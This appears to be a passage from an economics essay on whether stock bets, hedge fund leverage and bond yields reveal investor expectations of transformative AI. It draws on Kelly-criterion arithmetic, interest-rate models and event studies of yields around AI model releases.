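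He had worse luck with Nvidia, the company whose chips train most advanced AI. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano said he had been betting against the company since about 2016: "I've been destroyed on that bet." He thought Nvidia was too expensive because Google ought to be able to build competing chips. At the time of the interview, he gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 40% by 2040, and he owned a lot of stock in TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips.

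Christiano took AI very seriously and still lost money betting against its most famous supplier. He doubted one company's share price, but someone who thinks the whole AI boom is a bubble can lose money the same way. The saying applies to sceptics at least as much as to believers, because sceptics are the ones who short rising shares.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Chow and colleagues thanked for comments on their post, made a much larger bet in the other direction. He started a hedge fund called Situational Awareness in 2024 and bought AI-related shares with borrowed money. *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, by the columnist Aaron Brown (2026), reports that the fund returned 439% in the first half of 2026. Aschenbrenner told investors about the return on 24 July and suggested that it was a good time to add money. Six days later, after chip shares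 fell, the fund sold a large part of its stock holdings to the investment firm Citadel.

*How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) describes mounting margin calls and reported leverage of up to 400%. If that means the fund held positions worth four times its own capital, a 25% fall in the shares was enough to wipe out that capital. The fund's assets dropped from $45 billion to about $10 billion within the month. The larger figure may include borrowed money, since *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (Hedgeweek, 2026) puts the money the fund managed before the crisis at more than $20 billion.

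Brown's argument is that the 439% was itself evidence of too much borrowing. He uses a result from 1956 by John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, about how much to stake when the odds are in your favour. In its usual form for investments, a position of *f* times one's capital grows at a typical yearly rate of

*f*m − ½*f*²v²

above the return on cash. Here m is the average yearly gain over cash without leverage, and v is the volatility, meaning the size of a typical year's swing. The first term grows in proportion to the bet, but the second grows with its square, so past some point a bigger bet earns less. The best *f* is m/v².

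Brown supposes, very generously, that a portfolio of AI shares gains 40% a year more than cash with a volatility of 50%. The best leverage is then 1.6. Putting other values into the formula shows what happens to a trader with the same excellent shares and a different amount of debt:

| Position as a multiple of capital | Typical yearly growth compared with cash |
|---|---|
| 1 | +32% |
| 1.6 | +38% |
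| 3.2 | 0% |
| 4 | −33% |

With positions worth four times their capital, the trader typically loses a third of their money every year on an investment that gains 40% a year on average. Going from no leverage to the best leverage adds only six percentage points to the typical annual return, so a cautious investor gives up little. Brown calculates that a fund at the best leverage would return 439% in six months less than once in a century. He assumes the gain and the volatility, and an unusual boom could exceed them, but the forced sale a few weeks later fits his explanation better than pure skill.

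The fund's latest results are less disastrous than the headlines from July. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Cristian Dina, 2026) reports that the fund lost 67% in July and 65% over the third quarter, but was still up 88.5% for the year to the end of September. These figures are consistent, since a fund that grows to 5.39 times its starting value and then loses 65% is left with about 1.89 times that value. People who invested at the end of June had therefore lost about two-thirds of their money by the end of September, even though those who invested in January had nearly doubled theirs.

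Aschenbrenner has not changed his forecast. In the same letter, dated 24 November, he predicted superintelligence in 2028. But his fund has stopped borrowing and suspended short selling, and he promised investors "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never". He may borrow again at lower levels, and Hedgeweek, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that he has discussed this with banks.

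Nobody yet knows whether he is right about 2028, so his fund isn't an example of an irrational market ruining a correct forecaster. It shows that betting on AGI can be very profitable and that borrowing can erase most of the gains in a month. The same thing happened to many small investors in South Korea, who, according to Brown, had borrowed record amounts to buy chip shares and faced margin calls in the same week.

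The fund's stake of about $5 billion in the AI company Anthropic held up best. Anthropic's shares don't trade on a stock exchange and banks won't lend against them, so no lender could force a sale. Brown finds the same pattern in older bets. Michael Burry, the investor made famous by *The Big Short*, was right about the collapse of subprime mortgages in 2005–08, but his clients nearly forced him out of the trade before it paid. Citadel's two largest funds lost about half their value in 2008 and survived largely because their investors could not withdraw their money.

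## Whether interest rates show what investors expect from AI

Shorting bonds is a bet on AGI only if interest rates rise when investors come to expect AGI. Chow and colleagues thought rates would rise, because people who expect AGI to make them rich or kill them have little reason to save. Other economists have since built models in which rates rise for a different reason, and some in which rates fall. US bond yields have tended to fall around the release of new AI models.

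### Theory gives both answers

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) adds competition to own capital to the 2023 argument. In its model, transformative AI replaces all human workers, and their wages go to whoever owns capital, such as factories or company shares, when the AI arrives. In the main version, someone with 10% more capital gets 10% more of that income. People therefore save heavily beforehand, but nobody gains a larger share because everyone does the same.

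All this saving pushes down the ordinary return on capital. But money that is lent out can't also buy capital, so lenders give up part of their claim on AI's earnings and want a high interest rate in return. One-year rates come out at 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the race.

The result depends on bonds not counting in the race for a claim on AI's earnings. If a government bond secured the same claim as a company share, lenders would need no compensation, and the extra saving would tend to push interest rates down. Actual rates are also far below the model's. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) put the two-year Treasury yield at 4.86% on 12 November, before subtracting inflation.

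A year later, the same economist got nearly the opposite result. In the 2026 model (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return that shares pay over safe assets, rises from 6% to more than 20%.

The difference comes from who buys the bonds. In Andrews and Farboodi's account, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. Other people own few shares, and AI may make their work less valuable. If these people set the price of safe bonds, the interest rate depends on how rich *they* expect to be. People who expect to become poorer will save even at a very low interest rate.

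The Ramsey rule still works here, but g has to be the consumption growth of the people buying the bonds. If they expect their consumption to shrink by 1% a year, the interest rate is zero with the earlier values of σ = 1 and ρ = 1%. Using the whole economy's 11% growth as g would wrongly predict a rate of 12%.

Chow and colleagues answered worries about inequality by arguing that a rich minority could raise rates by itself. Shareholders who expect huge gains would want to borrow at a rate near zero, and if they could borrow without limit, they would push the rate back up. The rate can therefore stay low only if something limits their borrowing, such as the risk of the shares or lenders' demands for collateral. This is plausible because margin calls limit even investors who are very confident about AI.

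Nicholas Decker made a simpler objection in January 2025, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*. Economic growth can bring better or entirely new goods, as well as more of the same ones. If goods improve while their prices stay the same, a dollar may be worth more to its owner in the future than it is today. For example, someone who expects to buy a treatment for ageing in 2040 has a strong reason to save, however rich they expect to be. Chow and colleagues accept that the link between growth and interest rates can fail in models where the variety of goods grows. The objection doesn't affect the part of their argument about extinction.

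### What bond yields did around 30 model releases

Andrews and Farboodi studied how bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, and again with 30 days on each side.

Yields fell and were still lower six weeks after the release. In the longer window, the average fall was more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities. Real yields, measured by inflation-linked bonds, followed the same pattern.

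To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real ones, and counted how often the random dates gave equally extreme results. They also split the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the release date (17 releases) or later (13 releases). The table gives the p-values, corrected for the number of bonds tested.

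| Releases | 15 days each side | 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| 17 where forecasts moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 13 where forecasts moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 |

The 0.039 means that if releases had no connection with yields, and their dates were random within each year, a result this extreme would occur about 4% of the time. With the longer window it would occur about 13% of the time, which is weak evidence. Because there were two windows to choose from, a fair overall figure is twice the smaller one, or 0.078, which is above the usual 5% threshold. A second test, which keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the yield data in time, gives 0.080 and 0.150.

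The 17 releases that brought forecasts forward are much stronger evidence, because even the doubled figure is only 0.014. In the shorter window, yields also tended to fall more when the forecast moved forward by more, but that relationship disappears in the longer window.

Thirty dates is still a small sample. Dropping any one date makes little difference, but dropping certain groups of two or three removes the statistical significance. One date, 14 March 2023, came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, when investors had other reasons to buy safe bonds.

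The timing is also a little hard to explain with leaks. Yields started falling 10 to 15 trading days before the release, so bond traders would have needed to hear about new models two or three weeks ahead for leaks to account for the whole pattern. Andrews and Farboodi point out that outside experts sometimes get early access, but their example with a definite lead time is GPT-4.5, which one evaluator received seven days early.

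### Why good news about AI might lower yields

If the Ramsey rule is right and everyone shares in growth, falling yields mean investors expected less growth or thought an extreme outcome was less likely. An extreme outcome here is one that makes money useless, either extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, to explain the fall in yields, an average AI release would have to lower expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points.

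Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.93 points, nearly all of the yearly chance of transformative AI in Cotra's forecast. Investors would have had to start with something like her timeline in late 2022 and then almost completely abandon it, while Metaculus forecasters became more than 95% sure of human-level AI by 2040. This is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves look for other explanations.

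They can also reject the idea that only the chance of an extreme outcome changed. If money became useless, owners of ordinary and inflation-linked Treasury bonds would be hurt equally, so a change in the chance of that happening should not affect the ratio of the bonds' prices. Around the releases, long-term ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones, so investors may also have come to expect lower inflation.

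Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron offer a more optimistic explanation in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Faster growth brings the government much more tax revenue but raises its spending only slightly, so its debt becomes safer and investors accept a lower yield. Based on Congressional Budget Office estimates, spending falls by only about eight cents for every dollar of revenue lost when growth slows.

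By their calculation, an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more and lower yields by about 70 basis points. In an earlier version of the event study, the 10-year yield fell by 9 basis points around the 17 releases. Investors would only have to raise their growth forecasts by about a hundredth of a percentage point to cause that fall, which is far easier to believe than a collapse in expected growth.

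But the $1.3 trillion depends on many assumptions. On current plans, the government's total deficit over the next 30 years, excluding interest, has a present value of $12.5 trillion, so its debt has value only because investors assume large surpluses after 2055. Congress could also use the extra revenue to cut taxes, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

If AI news made the US government a safer borrower, the price of insurance against its default should fall around model releases. Andrews and Farboodi find no clear pattern in that price. The insurance doesn't cover inflation, which can also reduce the real value of government debt, but a lower risk of inflation wouldn't explain why yields on inflation-linked bonds fell.

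In Ricardo Caballero's explanation, AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and they save a large share of their gains. The extra savings push interest rates down, even if almost everyone expects to consume more. If this explains the falls in rates, people's wealth should rise around releases. But neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price responded consistently. The gains might have gone to owners of private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

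PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* estimates that about half of the fall in long-term yields came from a lower term premium, the extra yield investors want for holding one long bond instead of a series of short ones. So only the other half reflects lower expectations for future short-term rates, the part that a change in expected growth would affect most directly.

### Open models seem to have the opposite effect

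Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the exercise with 47 models released up to August 2025, including 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Long-term yields fell by about 10 basis points around closed releases, as before, but rose by about 10 basis points around open-weight ones. Across all 47 releases, the effect was roughly zero.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive moved similarly around both kinds of release. If yields mainly followed beliefs about how soon AGI will come, the same should have been true of yields. Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who will profit from AI. Open models might spread the gains more widely, or lead more companies to borrow to build their own systems.

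The result also gives reason for caution about choosing dates. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved Metaculus forecasts earlier and those that moved them later, although that difference was the strongest result in the other study. Andrews and Farboodi report that their findings hold when they add Meta and DeepSeek, two companies that released open-weight models. The two studies also cover different periods. The rise around open releases is the less certain half of the new finding, since some tests could not distinguish it from the general upward trend in yields.

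Whatever caused the falls, they had little effect on the overall level of interest rates. Thirty falls of 10 basis points would add up to three percentage points, but the 10-year real yield was slightly higher at the end of 2025 than at the end of 2022. Other news must have pushed yields up by at least as much as AI releases pushed them down.

### Why real yields were so high in 2026

In August 2026, the 30-year US real yield was about 3%, close to an 18-year high, according to the Reuters analysis *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026). British and German 10-year real yields were around their highest in more than a decade. The 2023 model gives a 30-year rate of 2.8% even with no chance of transformative AI, so a 3% yield isn't high by that standard and doesn't show that investors had started to expect it.

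The investors and analysts Reuters interviewed mostly blamed borrowing. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, against $108 billion in all of 2025, largely to pay for AI data centres. Governments were also borrowing heavily, with the US deficit heading for $1.9 trillion, about 6% of GDP. Strong economic growth and expected increases in central bank rates also contributed.

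Halperin had already named data-centre borrowing as a likely cause in March, and such borrowing can raise rates even if nobody expects explosive growth. Suppose a company thinks a new data centre will earn 9% a year. It will be willing to borrow at 6%, and if many companies do the same, they will have to offer higher rates to attract enough lenders. This only requires companies to expect enough paying customers and lenders to expect repayment. Railway companies could have raised interest rates in the same way.

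The economist Robin Brooks thinks the US government's deficit matters much more for interest rates than data centres do. *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks, 2026) compares how much each part of the US economy saves and borrows. During the technology boom around 2000, companies outside finance invested so much that, as a group, they became net borrowers. In early 2026 they were still net savers, while the government was borrowing on a huge scale.

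The deficit is larger than the technology companies' borrowing. Even if they kept borrowing at the same pace all year, they would raise about $350 billion, less than a fifth of what the government needs. But the deficit had been close to 6% of GDP for several years, whereas the companies' borrowing suddenly more than doubled, so data centres may explain more of the rise in yields than of their level. Companies can also push rates up while remaining net savers, by saving less than before. Brooks's figures end in March, before much of the year's borrowing. Christensen and Rudebusch discuss government debt and an AI productivity boom as separate forces that could raise interest rates, and the two could operate at once.

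### What the AI sell-offs showed

If AI had raised yields, this autumn's plentiful bad news for AI companies should have lowered them. On 15 October, the 10-year Treasury yield fell 9 basis points to 5.10% as investors worried about data-centre debt, even though two inflation reports had come out worse than expected, which should have raised yields. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, takes this as evidence that the earlier rise in yields mostly reflected strong growth, and that AI investment was a major source of that growth.

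A week later the 10-year yield fell 19.3 basis points, its biggest daily move since March 2023, while technology shares tumbled. But MarketWatch's *Treasury yields see extreme plunge. Why investors are ducking for cover* (2026) also mentions the conflict in the Middle East, France's financial problems and traders who had to close bets on higher yields.

The best test came on 5 November. KIRO 7's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% as investors worried that Democratic victories in the midterm elections would lead to bans on new data centres. A ban would reduce companies' need to borrow but leave the government's deficit mostly unchanged, so Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, calls the week a "natural experiment".

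He reports that two-year and 10-year yields fell that week, but the "10y10y forward" did not. That forward rate is the interest rate that bond prices imply for a 10-year loan starting in 10 years. He concludes that deficits, not AI, had raised long-term yields.

That conclusion goes too far, because a burst of data-centre construction would mainly raise interest rates over the next few years. If AI borrowing had been holding up the 10-year yield, a threatened ban would lower that yield and leave the forward rate unchanged, which is what happened. The fall was not trivial. dpa-AFX's *Ten-Year Treasury Yield Slumps To Lowest Level In Almost Two Months* (2026) reports that the 10-year yield reached its lowest level in almost two months that day. Brooks has a better case about very long-term rates, which showed no sign of an AI effect.

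The fall in the 10-year yield doesn't prove that AI borrowing had raised it, because frightened investors sell shares and buy government bonds whatever the cause of their fear. By 12 November the yield was back at 5.10%. Investors had turned their attention to inflation and central bank rates, although technology shares were falling again. Yields dropped again on 20 November as investors stayed wary of AI shares. Dow Jones' *U.S. Treasury Yields Fall as Investors Seek Safe-Haven Assets* (2026) attributes that fall to demand for safe assets.

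Yields fell both when AI companies released better models and when investors doubted that data centres would be profitable. These findings are compatible, because a new model is news about what AI can do, while the autumn's scares were about profits, construction and debt. But nobody could tell from a fall in yields alone whether the news about AI was good or bad.

### What would separate the explanations

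The most useful number to watch is Brooks's forward rate in real terms, the inflation-adjusted interest rate for a loan from 2036 to 2046, calculated from inflation-linked bonds. If investors expected explosive growth or extinction by the 2040s, this rate should already be very high. Borrowing for data centres over the next few years would have little effect on it. Deficits could raise it, but they don't change on the day an AI company releases a model, so they wouldn't explain a jump in the rate that day.

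Suppose a new model greatly exceeds forecasts and, within days, this forward rate jumps in the US, Britain and Germany without any news about budgets or borrowing. That would be good evidence that investors had started to expect transformative AI. So far the evidence points the other way, since 10-year and 20-year real yields fell around the releases that most impressed forecasters.

The effects of data-centre borrowing and deficits could be separated only if technology companies cut their borrowing sharply while the deficit stayed the same. Share prices would also have to stay steady, because panicked investors buying bonds would push yields down too. If real yields then fell by half a point, data centres were an important cause, but if yields barely moved, Brooks is probably right.

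A jump in the forward rate would be more informative than the lack of one, because the rate might not rise even if investors became convinced that AGI is coming. This could happen if people who expect AI to make them poorer set the price of safe bonds, as in the 2026 model.
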